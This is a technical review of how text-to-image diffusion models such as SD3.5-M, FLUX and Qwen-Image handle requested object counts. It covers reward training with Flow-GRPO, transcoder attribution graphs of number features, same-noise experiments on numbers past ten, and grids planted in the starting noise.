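For each prompt, the model draws a group of pictures. If the prompt asks for N objects and the detector finds n, the counting reward is

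r = 1 − |n − N| / N

Each picture's reward is then compared with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four pictures for the prompt "four dogs" contain 4, 3, 5 and 4 dogs. Their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The two correct pictures get A = +1 and the others get −1. Training raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to the correct pictures and lowers it for the others. If all four pictures had five dogs, their rewards would be equal and the group would provide no training signal for the count.

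The ordinary sampler for SD3.5-M is deterministic, so its steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO adds a little random noise at each step during training, so the same prompt and starting noise can produce different pictures. It also saves time by using fewer denoising steps in training than in normal use.

Unlike Counting Guidance and D2D, this approach needs no gradient from the counter, so it can use an ordinary detector. The comparison within groups also cancels the division by N, so requests for many objects would not automatically get a weaker training signal. The extra computation happens during training, and afterwards the model generates images at its usual speed.

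The counter may not have to be accurate. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) used CLIP to supply the rewards for a model that fills in masked patches, and the model's counting improved even though CLIP is weak with numbers. The proposed explanation is that CLIP only has to rank the pictures in a group. To check this, the researchers took correct pictures for ten counting prompts and compared their CLIP scores under the original prompt with their scores when the number in the prompt was halved or doubled. This is a lenient test, since ranking a group of pictures for "four dogs" often means telling four dogs from five.

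### What the benchmark score hides

Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's overall GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Without other evidence, this gain could reflect pictures that suit the detector, because Flow-GRPO's reward relies on the same kind of automatic evaluation as the benchmark. GenEval's official detector is Mask2Former, as *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) notes. The evaluation also marks some correct pictures wrong. In *EPIC* (2026), a study of prompts with several requirements, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them right. *EPIC* describes the benchmark as largely saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for it to separate them.

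Zhao and colleagues' hand counts are a better test, and they extend to ten objects. GenEval's counting prompts, which Flow-GRPO's training prompts imitate, stop at four. These are the tuned model's scores on the simplest GeckoNum prompts:

| Requested count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 43.8% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

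The success up to four objects is real, because people rather than a detector counted them. The tuned SD3.5-M did slightly better than GPT-4o at four objects but much worse at five. The 2.5% at seven objects is one correct picture out of 40.

Other models also get worse between four and five objects, but less abruptly. GPT-4o lost 21 percentage points and FLUX.1-pro lost 19, while the tuned SD3.5-M lost 51. The tuned model's drop comes exactly where its rewards stopped, which suggests that the training taught it to draw two, three and four objects without teaching it a method that also works for seven.

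It is harder to judge how much carried over to five and six objects, because Zhao and colleagues give no scores for SD3.5-M before reward training. The 43.8% at five could therefore be a large gain or none. Yue and Vance found that reward-tuned versions of SD3.5-M followed requests for two to eight objects more reliably, but not requests for twelve or more, which suggests that the training helps somewhat with nearby counts but not with much larger ones.

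### Going beyond the numbers in training

Rewarding larger counts too is an obvious next step. The graded reward would still work when no picture is exactly right, since fifteen objects would score higher than twelve for a request of twenty. But the detector would have to count crowds, and its undercounting could teach the model to draw too many objects. Including larger numbers in training also may not be enough, since a LoRA that Yue and Vance trained on crowds of 12 to 30 learned counts only up to about 12.

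Some diffusion models can draw more objects than any of their training images contained, but they do this from a list of object locations, not from a number word. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on simple rendered scenes of one to three objects, with each object's location as input. One model could draw up to seven objects, while another failed when given more than three locations.

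Bradley's analysis centres on whether a model works locally, meaning that its prediction at each pixel depends only on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. A local model trained on scenes of one to three objects can treat a scene of seven as seven small scenes, each like those in its training data. A model that responds to the whole list of locations at once has had no training on lists of seven. Both kinds of model can fit the training data, so training won't necessarily produce a local one.

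A number word offers no such shortcut, because it doesn't give each object a place. MOSAIC's one-hot models had no way to represent a request for eleven objects, because their input had only ten entries. A model with a text encoder can accept the word "eleven", but the GeckoNum scores suggest that it learns little about drawing eleven objects from correct drawings of two, three and four.

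## Tracing number features inside FLUX.1, June 2026

Training experiments show which counts a model can learn, but not where in the network counting errors arise. In June 2026, Mazur and colleagues examined the internals of FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that generates an image in four denoising steps. Their work mostly concerns colours, styles and ambiguous words, but an appendix includes a short case study on counting. In it, they asked whether the image side of the network encodes how many objects there are, and whether the text side encodes the right number.

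### Transcoders and features

In the blocks where FLUX.1 keeps text and image in separate streams, each stream goes through its own MLP after joint attention. An MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. It computes thousands of values for each position, few of which match a concept a person could name.

A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for one MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the idea for language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The transcoder receives the same input x as the MLP and learns to produce nearly the same output, ŷ:

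z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature's row of the matrix E determines what it responds to, and its column of D is the vector it adds to the output. If only two features are active, with activations of 3 and 0.5, the output is three times the first feature's vector plus half the second's, plus the constant c.

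Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder also takes the denoising step as an input, because the network handles almost pure noise at the first step and a nearly finished picture at the last. The training loss penalizes the difference between the transcoder's output ŷ and the MLP's real output. It also penalizes the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero. Each transcoder for FLUX.1[schnell] has 49,152 features, of which between 23 and 605 are active at a position on average, depending on the block and the stream.

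Features come without labels, so researchers name each one by looking at the words or image patches that activate it most. For example, one text feature in the thirteenth block responds to phrases such as "Four photos", and another to plurals such as "Several different kites".

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows which earlier features raised or lowered a chosen feature, the target. Contributions inside a neural network don't normally add up, because attention and normalization are nonlinear. Mazur and colleagues therefore run the model once on a prompt, record the attention weights and normalization factors, and hold them fixed. The target's value before the ReLU, h, then becomes a sum:

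h = constant + Σ aᵢwᵢ + remainder

Here aᵢ is the activation of earlier feature i, and wᵢ is how much one unit of that activation raises or lowers the target. The remainder contains the direct contributions of the encoded prompt and the noisy image, plus anything the transcoders don't reproduce. For example, a text feature for "three" with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the target, while another feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of −0.2 subtracts 1. Because joint attention connects the streams, text features can appear in the graph of an image feature.

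The program then traces the most influential of these features back to their sources, up to 1,000 features. It merges all the positions where the same feature is active and drops the weakest nodes. A typical graph for an image feature then has about 310 nodes. A person groups the nodes that have the same meaning, such as all the features for "three".

To check the graphs, Mazur and colleagues switched off single features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. For image targets, the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.68, so the graphs are a useful but rough guide to which features matter.

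### One, three and five red apples

Comparing prompts revealed a feature in the image stream of the fifteenth block that is five times as active for five apples as for one. It is about equally active for three and five, so it seems to indicate that there are several apples but not how many.

The graphs of this feature for one, three and five red apples have almost the same image-stream part. They differ in the text stream:

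| Prompt | Number features active in the text stream |
|---|---|
| One red apple | "one", "single" |
| Three red apples | Mainly "three", with some "two" and "several" |
| Five red apples | "two", "three", "four", "five", "six", "seven", "eight", "several" |

Mazur and colleagues suggest that this blurred representation of "five" may cause counting errors. This would fit with models commonly drawing three objects more reliably than five. It would also mean that part of the problem arises before the image network arranges any objects.

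A mixture of features can still be precise. If "five" is the most active and "four" and "six" are weaker, the combination identifies five as clearly as a single feature would. The case study lists the active features but not their relative strengths. The graph also depends on the choice of target. A feature for "several" will draw on many words that imply more than one object, and its graph may leave out some of what the text stream encodes about the number five. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same target gave a much cleaner graph for three apples.

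### Amplifying one numeral at a time

The graphs suggest that number features in the text influence the image, and Mazur and colleagues tested this by changing those features in the original model. They took all the features for one numeral and multiplied their activations by 30 at every position and denoising step. All 16 prompts asked for five objects, and each was run with five seeds. There were five conditions: no change, or amplification of "three", "four", "five" or "seven".

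One annotator counted the objects without knowing which numeral had changed. The annotator did see the prompt, unlike those who counted for GeckoNum, so the request for five could have influenced the count in doubtful cases. The averages leave out five unclear pictures per condition.

| Amplified numeral | Average number of objects | Change from baseline | Excess over the numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
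| None | 5.31 | – | – |
| Three | 4.33 | −0.98 | 1.33 |
| Four | 5.49 | +0.18 | 1.49 |
| Five | 6.44 | +1.13 | 1.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 | +2.74 | 1.05 |

Amplifying larger numerals produced more objects, but the average count never matched the amplified numeral. Amplifying "four" produced about five and a half objects on average. Amplifying "five" moved the average away from five, even though the prompt also specified five.

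The order of the results is probably reliable. The first version of the experiment, which used the single prompt "five red apples" and 20 seeds per condition, gave averages in the same order (4.45, 5.00, 6.30 and 8.15). For the larger test, Mazur and colleagues also had a vision-language model count the objects. Its counts matched the annotator's exactly on 72% of the pictures and were within one object on 96%, and its averages differed from the annotator's by at most 0.4. The gap between amplifying "four" and changing nothing was only 0.18, so it means little by itself.

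### Ordered numerals without exact values

Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model represents which numerals are larger but has no precise representation of their values. The experiment supports the claim about order well, because amplifying "three" reduced the count, which should not have happened if the features meant only "several objects". The features are also specific to particular numerals, unlike CountSteer's steering vector.

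The spacing between the numerals also seems roughly right. Going from "three" to "seven" adds 3.7 objects, close to the expected four. All four averages are 1.0 to 1.5 objects too high, which looks more like a fairly constant surplus than a confusion of values. The surplus could come from the intervention, since multiplying an activation by 30 takes it far outside its usual range. It could also come from the model, which drew slightly too many objects even without the intervention.

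It is harder to tell from averages whether the values are precise. An average of 6.44 could come from pictures that nearly all have six or seven objects, or from a mixture of threes and tens. In the first case the model would have a fairly precise value that is too high, and in the second only a loose one. Telling these cases apart requires the spread of the counts, but Mazur and colleagues report only the means.

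The link between the blurred text representation and wrong counts is also unproven. The first version of the paper said the blur caused the failure of exact counting, but the revised version of October 2026 dropped that claim. Amplifying a numeral shows that its features influence the count, but it doesn't make the representation of "five" sharper. A more direct experiment would suppress the features for "three", "four", "six", "seven" and "eight" when the prompt asks for five objects, and check whether more images contain exactly five.

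These results need not conflict with ATHENA's, in which strengthening the number word made the pictures more accurate. ATHENA works on the predicted noise, at a strength its developers chose for accuracy. Mazur and colleagues multiplied one group of internal features by 30, a much cruder change meant to reveal what the features do. Weaker amplification of "five" might improve the count, but they used only one strength in the counting test.

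### When the text has its effect

Attribution graphs give some indirect support for steering only the early denoising steps, as CountCluster, CountSteer and ATHENA do. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features of various kinds at each of the four steps. The text stream's share of the attribution fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. In a separate test, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

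If number features work the same way, the number word has to act within the first step or two. The counting experiment can't confirm this because it amplified the numerals at all four steps. The timing varies between models. FLUX.1-dev showed almost the same shift from text to image as the four-step version, but in SD3.5-M the text side still held about a third of the attribution at a late stage, compared with 6% in both FLUX models. A number word might therefore keep its influence longer in SD3.5-M.

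### Requests for none

A related case study suggests why models did so badly on GeckoNum's prompts for zero objects. Given "a room without a cat", FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws the cat. Its text stream contains features for emptiness that respond to "without", but amplifying them by a factor of 30 left the cat out of only 10 of 80 pictures, compared with 7 when nothing was changed. Suppressing the features for the cat removed it from all 80.

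The text features for "three" and "seven" clearly affect the picture, while those for "without" hardly do. Mentioning a cat seems to be enough to produce one, even after the word "without". This explanation is based on prompts about absent objects in a single model, and Mazur and colleagues did not test the word "zero".

### Parts of the network outside the graphs

Mazur and colleagues' search for number features was exploratory. They inspected about 2,000 of the 1.6 million features in their 32 transcoders (roughly 0.1%). They ranked candidates by a score that favours strong peaks but penalizes features that are rarely among the most active, so a feature for exactly seven objects could easily have ranked too low to be noticed. They found a feature for "several" in the image stream, but that is little reason to think that features for exact counts don't exist.

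Each graph also explains only one feature, on one prompt, at one denoising step. Each trace takes 30 to 60 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so comparing many numbers, objects and seeds is slow. For image targets, earlier features accounted on average for 46% of the quantity the graph is meant to explain. Another 30% came from errors, meaning contributions that the transcoders missed or that the program did not trace further. Information about the exact count could be in that 30%.

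Because the graph holds the attention weights fixed, it shows what information moves between positions but not why one position attends to another. If the number word affects the count by changing which patches attend to one another, for instance by keeping two half-formed apples apart, that effect will not appear as a number feature. The graph also doesn't show the number word's second route, through the pooled CLIP vector, because it treats the scaling and shifting factors as constants.

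The transcoders cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so the graphs cannot show how a feature for "several" leads to a particular number of apples. The amplification experiment avoids part of this problem because it used the complete model and measured the number of objects in the finished pictures. But Mazur and colleagues report no experiment that changes the "several" feature itself, so the numerals may affect the count through that feature or in some other way.

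Mazur and colleagues also trained transcoders for FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-M but did not repeat the counting study on either model. FLUX.1[schnell] uses no guidance and far fewer steps than those models, so its number features may behave differently. The team has released the FLUX.1[schnell] transcoders, so other researchers could try more numerals and weaker amplification. Mazur and colleagues never requested more than five objects or amplified a numeral above seven, so their test doesn't show whether the text side distinguishes twelve from twenty-five. Yue and Vance took up that question in November 2026.

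## What the number word does past ten: the same-noise experiments of November 2026

A model that draws eleven eggs when asked for thirteen may be following the number loosely, or it may draw about eleven whatever the number is. One picture can't show which, so Yue and Vance compared pictures made with only one thing changed, usually the number word, and checked whether larger requests gave more objects. They found that number words past ten still change the picture, but in some models the changes no longer bring the count closer to the request.

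### One change at a time

The five models are SDXL, SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image. The main test set has 64 everyday kinds of object, such as cribs, koalas and chandeliers. For each kind, Yue and Vance fixed the starting noise and ran prompts such as "a photo of twelve cribs", asking for 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects. Sampling was deterministic, so any difference between a model's pictures of twelve cribs and twenty cribs came from the number word.

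Three detectors counted the objects in every picture, but they had trouble when there were many objects. SAM 3 found none of the requested objects in 39% of the pictures FLUX.2 [klein] made when asked for 12 to 30 objects. Comparisons between models therefore use human counts, which cover 16 kinds of object per model. Across all the experiments, people counted the objects in 3,088 pictures. They clicked once on each object of the named kind, then said whether the objects really looked like that kind. They never saw the requested number or the model's name.

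People also make counting errors. When new people recounted 96 of SD3.5-M's pictures, 71% of the final counts stayed the same. But on clean test pictures with 12 to 30 objects, all 32 final counts were right, so the generated crowds themselves are hard to count, even for careful people.

### Same-noise order

The main measure is the same-noise order. It uses every pair of requests that share a starting noise and gave different numbers of objects:

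order = pairs in which the larger request gave more objects / all pairs with different counts

Suppose requests for 12, 16, 20 and 25 cribs from the same starting noise produce 7, 9, 6 and 8 cribs. These four pictures form six pairs. The larger request produced more cribs in three pairs (12 and 16, 12 and 25, 20 and 25) and fewer in the other three, so the order is 3/6, or 0.5. A model whose counts don't depend on the requested number would score about 0.5 over many pictures. If the four requests had produced 7, 8, 9 and 10 cribs, the order would be 1, even though every picture has too few cribs.

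Even a model that follows the number will not score 1 if its estimates are rough. As a reference, Yue and Vance used their simulated loose estimator, which answers a request for c objects with

n = round(c · eˢᶻ)

where z is a fresh random value from a normal distribution and s, set to 0.30 or 0.45, determines how rough the estimates are. For a request of 20, about two-thirds of its answers fall between 15 and 27 with s = 0.30, and between 13 and 31 with s = 0.45. After allowing for people's counting errors, its order for requests of 12 to 25 is about 0.79 with the smaller s and 0.72 with the larger.

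Exact accuracy and relative error can't replace the same-noise order, because a program that always draws sixteen objects can beat the looser estimator on both. In a test that asks equally often for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects, that program would be exactly right 20% of the time. Qwen-Image, the most accurate of the five models, scored 21% on those requests. The program gets no credit on the same-noise order, because all its pairs are ties.

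### How far each model follows the number

The table gives the order and the median number of objects according to people, for the same 16 kinds of object.

| Model | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Median drawn for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 4, 8, 3.5, 2, 1.5 |
| SD3.5-M | 0.80 | 0.57 | 6.5, 6.5, 6, 8.5, 4.5 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 14, 10, 14, 18, 18 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 12, 15, 19, 20, 9 |
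| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 12, 12, 15.5, 16, 15 |

All five models follow the requested number when it is small. For requests between 12 and 25, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still follow it about as closely as a rough estimate would, while FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-M show little sign of following it.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 kinds of object. For requests of 12 to 25, the 95% interval is 0.43 to 0.69 for SD3.5-M, 0.53 to 0.78 for SDXL, 0.62 to 0.84 for FLUX.2 [klein] and 0.65 to 0.90 for Qwen-Image. FLUX.1-dev's order over 12 to 30 is 0.36 (0.23 to 0.49), so it tends to draw fewer objects when asked for more. When the models are compared on the same objects, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image are clearly above FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-M. SDXL could belong with either pair.

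Yue and Vance define a model's reach as the range over which it follows the number. They say it ends soon after ten for FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-M, and at about twenty-five for FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image. The exact end depends on the method. One method uses the first three neighbouring requests whose order is as low as that of an extremely rough estimator, with s above 1. It gives 8 for FLUX.1-dev, 12 for SDXL, 16 for SD3.5-M and 25 for the other two. Another fits a curve that rises with the request and then stays flat. The curve bends at 4 objects for FLUX.1-dev, 11 for SDXL, 6.5 for SD3.5-M and 13 to 15 for the other two. The first method also gives the looser estimator a reach below 30 in more than a third of simulations, although that estimator never stops following the number.

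How far past ten the number word still affects the count also depends on the objects. On a second set of objects, chosen because SAM 3 could detect them well, SDXL's order at 12 to 30 was 0.77 instead of 0.63, and FLUX.1-dev's was 0.52 instead of 0.36. SDXL kept drawing more of these objects as the requested number rose to 30, for which it typically drew 43.

FLUX.2 [klein] draws a median of 20 objects when asked for twenty-five but only 9 when asked for thirty, and its order is 0.30 lower on pairs that include thirty than on the rest. The model may have learned the word "thirty" badly, or it may fail at every number of about that size. To find out, Yue and Vance also asked for 22, 27, 35 and 40 objects. According to two of the three detectors, "thirty" gave fewer objects than the average of "twenty-seven" and "thirty-five", but the difference could be chance. "Forty" also gave fewer than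 "twenty-five", so the word "thirty" is unlikely to be the whole problem.

Much of Qwen-Image's exact accuracy comes from arranging objects in grids. When it was asked for twelve objects, people counted exactly twelve in 63% of its pictures, but the share of exact pictures fell to 25% for sixteen and to zero for thirty. Of its 17 exact pictures for 12 to 30 objects, ten were complete grids, with the same number of objects in every row.

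Compression and small image sizes could have lowered some scores. Qwen-Image ran in a compressed 4-bit form to fit on one graphics processor, and Qwen-Image, SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev all drew smaller images than their developers recommend. Image size doesn't explain the result for SD3.5-M, at least, because its order for 12, 20 and 30 objects, measured with SAM 3, was 0.38 at its native resolution.

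### Is there room for more objects?

A model might stop adding objects because it draws them too large. SD3.5-M's objects shrink as the requested number rises to about ten, then stay the same size, each typically covering 6–11% of the picture. Thirty objects that each covered 7% would need about twice the area of the picture.

To test this, Yue and Vance added "seen from far away" to the prompt. The objects shrank to about half their former area, and the typical crowd grew to 9 or 10 objects, but the extra room didn't make the model follow the number. The crowd was no larger for thirty than for twelve, and the order, measured with SAM 3, rose only from 0.46 to 0.54, a difference that chance could explain.

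Asking for "tiny" objects shrank them less but had a larger effect, raising the order to 0.65 by SAM 3's counts and 0.62 by OWLv2's. Grounding DINO's counts showed no clear improvement, and people did not count the objects in these pictures.

### A new number, a new seed or a new spelling

In SD3.5-M, changing a large number word does change the count, so an order near 0.5 doesn't mean that the word has no effect. Yue and Vance measured the size of a change as the difference in log(1 + n), where n is the number of objects. Going from 7 objects to 9 is a change of 0.22, and going from 7 to 15 is a change of 0.69. The table gives the average change for all 64 kinds of object, based on SAM 3's counts.

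| What changes | Requests for 2, 4 and 8 | Requests for 12, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The seed | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The spelling, from "twelve" to "12" | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photo" to "photograph" | 0.18 | 0.42 |

For small requests, changing the requested number affects the count about twice as much as changing the seed, and usually in the right direction. For large requests, replacing "twelve" with "thirty" affects the count little more than replacing "photo" with "photograph". Human counts support the comparison with the seed: changing the number had 2.8 times the effect of changing the seed for small requests and 0.9 times for large ones. If the model were estimating the number loosely, the ratio for large requests would be between 1.4 and 1.7.

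The pictures stay much the same when only the requested number changes. To compare layouts, Yue and Vance reduced each picture to a grey thumbnail of 24 × 24 cells and correlated the thumbnails. For requests for large numbers, the correlation was 0.71 between pictures with the same noise but different requested numbers, and 0.10 between pictures with the same requested number but different noise.

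In SD3.5-M, changing the requested number altered the count about as much as changing the seed did, but this may be peculiar to that model. In FLUX.1-dev, going from twelve to twenty-five altered the count, as judged by people, 1.6 times as much as a new seed did, but didn't reliably raise or lower it.

### Redrawing only the fine noise

If the layout stays the same while the count changes, something finer than the layout must affect the count. To look for it, Yue and Vance replaced only the fine detail of the starting noise. A Fourier transform describes a grid of values as a sum of waves, some spanning the whole grid and others only a few cells. If F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of two starting noises, the mixed noise is

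z = inverse transform of [M · F₁ + (1 − M) · F₂]

M is 1 for waves that repeat at most f times across the picture and 0 for finer ones. With f = 8, the mixture keeps the first noise's broad pattern and takes everything finer than an eighth of the picture from the second. The mixture is still ordinary random noise, like the model's usual input.

The table gives SAM 3's results for SD3.5-M with requests of 12, 20 and 30. The last column is the change in count divided by the change that a new number causes.

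| Noise replaced | Thumbnail correlation with the original | Change in count, relative to a new number |
|---|---|---|
| Finer than 2 cycles | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Finer than 4 cycles | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Finer than 8 cycles | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Finer than 16 cycles (16 kinds of object) | 0.86 | 0.71 |

With eight cycles, the layout is preserved about as well as when the number word changes, but the count changes two-thirds as much. People's counts give nearly the same ratio, 0.69, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.20. The average change was 0.30, compared with 0.12 when different people counted the same pictures twice, so the effect is not a counting error.

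Fine noise also affects the count when the prompt asks for only a few objects, but the number word affects it much more. For requests of 2, 4 and 8, a new number changed the count 2.5 to 3.2 times as much as the redraws did in SAM 3's counts, but only about twice as much as the eight-cycle redraw in human counts. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image show a similar pattern. In these models, the redraws change the count about half as much as a new number does for requests within the models' reach, and about four-fifths as much near the end of that reach.

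These results qualify the claim by Zhao and colleagues that the noise fixes both the layout and the count, and the related account in *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models*. In SD3.5-M, the broad pattern of the noise fixes the composition, but the fine noise, the spelling of the number and even an unrelated word can change the count. Pictures with nearly the same composition can therefore contain quite different numbers of objects.

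SD3.5-M also shows little sign that each starting noise has a preferred number of objects. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, the kind of object accounted for 66% of the variation in SAM 3's counts, the starting noise for 8% and the requested number for 0.2%. The preferred numbers that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore come from their fine-tuning rather than from diffusion models in general.

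### Following the number through SD3.5-M

The text encoders could lose the number before the image network receives it. To check, Yue and Vance fitted a linear formula that estimates a number from SD3.5-M's pooled CLIP vector. They left one number word out of the fitting and tested whether the formula ranked it correctly. It did so in 89% of comparisons between large numbers and 98% of those between small ones. Information about which number is larger therefore reaches the image network in SD3.5-M. *DifFRACT* left open whether this happens for large numbers in FLUX.1.

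Over the first ten of 40 steps, changing "two" to "four" alters the image network's prediction 2.8 times as much as changing "two" to "2", but changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" alters it only 1.3 times as much as changing "twelve" to "12". Much of the network's response to a change in a large number therefore seems to come from the new word rather than the new quantity.

A large number word might also act too late, after the arrangement has formed. To test the timing, Yue and Vance changed the number word for only five steps. For example, a prompt might ask for four cribs during steps 0 to 4 and two cribs in every later step. With small numbers, changing the word during steps 0 to 4 altered the count for 58% of the kinds of object, and 76% of those changes were toward the substituted number. Changing it during steps 5 to 9 gave a similar result, and changing it later had almost no effect.

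Large number words affect the count just as early. Swapping "twelve" and "twenty-five" during the first five steps changed the count for 64% of the kinds of object, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction. Writing the number in digits during those steps changed 59% of the counts. When the words were swapped in steps 5 to 9, a larger share of the changes were in the right direction, but the average shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

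The number word also takes effect early in SDXL and FLUX.2 [klein]. When a large number changed the count in the right direction, the first ten or twelve steps produced nearly all of the change, as measured with SAM 3. This is less certain for FLUX.2 [klein], because the other two detectors did not count more objects for "twenty-five" than for "twelve", although people did.

The number word stops affecting the picture before the count is final. In SD3.5-M, the broad layout typically matches the finished picture by step 2. By step 9, SAM 3's count is close to the final one in only 47% of pictures for four objects and 28% for twenty-five. Part of this delay may come from the detector, since estimates of the finished picture are still blurred then.

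### Attempts to restore the effect of the number

Yue and Vance then tried several ways to make SD3.5-M follow large numbers. The table gives the order according to SAM 3. The rows for amplification and the text encoders compare 2 with 4 and 12 with 25, while the other rows cover 2 to 8 and 12 to 30.

| Version of SD3.5-M | Order, small requests | Order, large requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.86 | 0.50 |
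| Number word amplified | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Number changed in CLIP only | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Number changed in T5 only | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Reward training with Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Reward training with DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| LoRA trained on counted crowds | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| LoRA trained on the same crowds with shuffled numbers | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The amplification resembles ATHENA's static version. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, people counted exactly the requested number in only 4% of pictures, with or without amplification.

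Yue and Vance tested whether the difference between the model's predictions for "four" and "two" acts as a general instruction to draw more objects. When they added this difference to a request for twelve, the typical number of objects fell from eight to four. When they subtracted it instead, the number fell to two. What the model has learned about "four" therefore seems to be specific to small groups, not a general idea of more.

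The text encoder experiment gave CLIP one number and T5 another, to test whether one encoder was interfering with the other's signal. SD3.5-M followed small numbers from either encoder, but it didn't follow large numbers from either one. Giving one encoder an empty prompt didn't help with large numbers.

Extending the rewards to seven objects did little for requests above eleven. A version of SD3.5-M trained this way drew the exact number in 11% of pictures when asked for 10 to 30 objects, up from 6%. Most of the gain came at ten and eleven, and for requests of 12 to 30 it drew the exact number in only 3.5% of pictures.

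Yue and Vance trained the LoRA on 1,653 of SD3.5-M's own pictures of 12 to 30 objects, all captioned with the correct number, plus 384 pictures of two to four objects. They trained a second LoRA on the same pictures but swapped the caption numbers among the pictures of 12 to 30 objects. Training with correct captions raised exact accuracy for twelve objects from 13% to 38%, as judged by people. But the model also drew about twelve objects, the most common number in the 12-to-30 training pictures, when asked for sixteen, twenty or twenty-five.

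The LoRA with shuffled captions typically drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from twelve to twenty-five. SD3.5-M can therefore draw many objects from a prompt, but it doesn't connect each number with the right quantity. Among large requests, the LoRA with correct captions was not reliably better than the one with shuffled captions at drawing more objects for higher numbers, according to people's counts.

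The LoRA experiment is weak evidence that training cannot fix the problem, because it went through the pictures only about one and a half times, compared with about 400 times for the largest MOSAIC set. Yue and Vance acknowledge that they tried only one training method.

### Planting a grid in the starting noise

SD3.5-M draws large numbers of objects much more accurately when it receives the count as a faint picture. To make one, Yue and Vance had the model draw a few objects, cut one out, and pasted the requested number of copies in a grid on a plain background. They then mixed the encoded picture y with the starting noise ε:

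z = (1 − σ)y + σε, with σ = 0.909

The mixture is about 9% picture and 91% noise. SD3.5-M runs the last 31 of its 40 steps from this mixture, with the ordinary prompt and no further training.

People counted the results for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects. GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, the layout-conditioned models, received the same grids as boxes. The last column includes a picture only if the number was exact and people judged that the objects clearly looked like the requested kind.

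| Method | Exact | Exact and clearly recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, prompt only | 4% | 4% |
| SD3.5-M, planted grid | 59% | 53% |
| GLIGEN, boxes | 46% | 18% |
| InstanceAssemble, boxes | 68% | 38% |
| FLUX.2 [klein], prompt only | 13% | 8% |
| FLUX.2 [klein], planted grid | 93% | 68% |

The planted grid raised SD3.5-M's exact accuracy by far more than chance could explain. It is less certain that the planted grid beats GLIGEN or that InstanceAssemble beats the planted grid, because the intervals overlap (31–60% for GLIGEN, 40–76% for the planted grid and 58–78% for InstanceAssemble). GLIGEN often filled the boxes with the wrong objects, such as small houses instead of cribs. It also uses a much older base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the comparison is between base models as well as methods.

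Human counts mattered here because SAM 3 undercounted the objects in these pictures, by about eight for GLIGEN and five for InstanceAssemble. By SAM 3's count, across all 64 kinds of object, 47% of SD3.5-M's pictures from planted grids had exactly the requested number, compared with 37% of InstanceAssemble's, whereas the human counts put InstanceAssemble ahead. SAM 3 had also chosen the cut-outs for the grids, so its counts were not an independent check.

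The planted grid shows what the object looks like as well as where each copy goes, and both help. With requests for 12, 20 and 30, SAM 3 found the exact number in 52% of pictures when the grid showed the requested object, 35% when it showed another object of similar shape, and 24% when it showed plain ellipses in the object's average colour. With a sentence describing the same grid, such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", the figure was only 7%.

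Full rows also improved accuracy. By human count, planted grids gave the exact number in 59% of pictures when every row was full, but in 39% when the last row was incomplete. Irregular arrangements were less accurate than grids. Some of the success therefore depends on the regular pattern, and the 59% figure doesn't apply to natural-looking crowds.

### When the grid and the prompt disagree

The planted grid and the count-aware noise of Zhao and colleagues both match the number in the prompt. To find out whether the model follows the noise or the prompt when they differ, Yue and Vance planted one number and asked for another, such as planting a grid of twenty and asking for twelve. SD3.5-M, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev drew the number in the prompt in 0.7–3.5% of pictures. They kept the planted number in 50–64%, after subtracting the cases expected by chance.

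This test favours the grid, because in SD3.5-M the number word takes effect before the point where the planted run begins. A fairer version started earlier, with more noise, from pictures of about 18 objects, so SD3.5-M had to remove objects for a request of twelve or add them for twenty-five. The request for twelve reduced the number of objects in 98% of pictures, but the request for twenty-five increased it in only 18%. On average, the model drew 8 objects for twelve and 11 for twenty-five, and the order was 0.51. The same test with small numbers, starting from three objects and asking for two or four, gave an order of 0.96.

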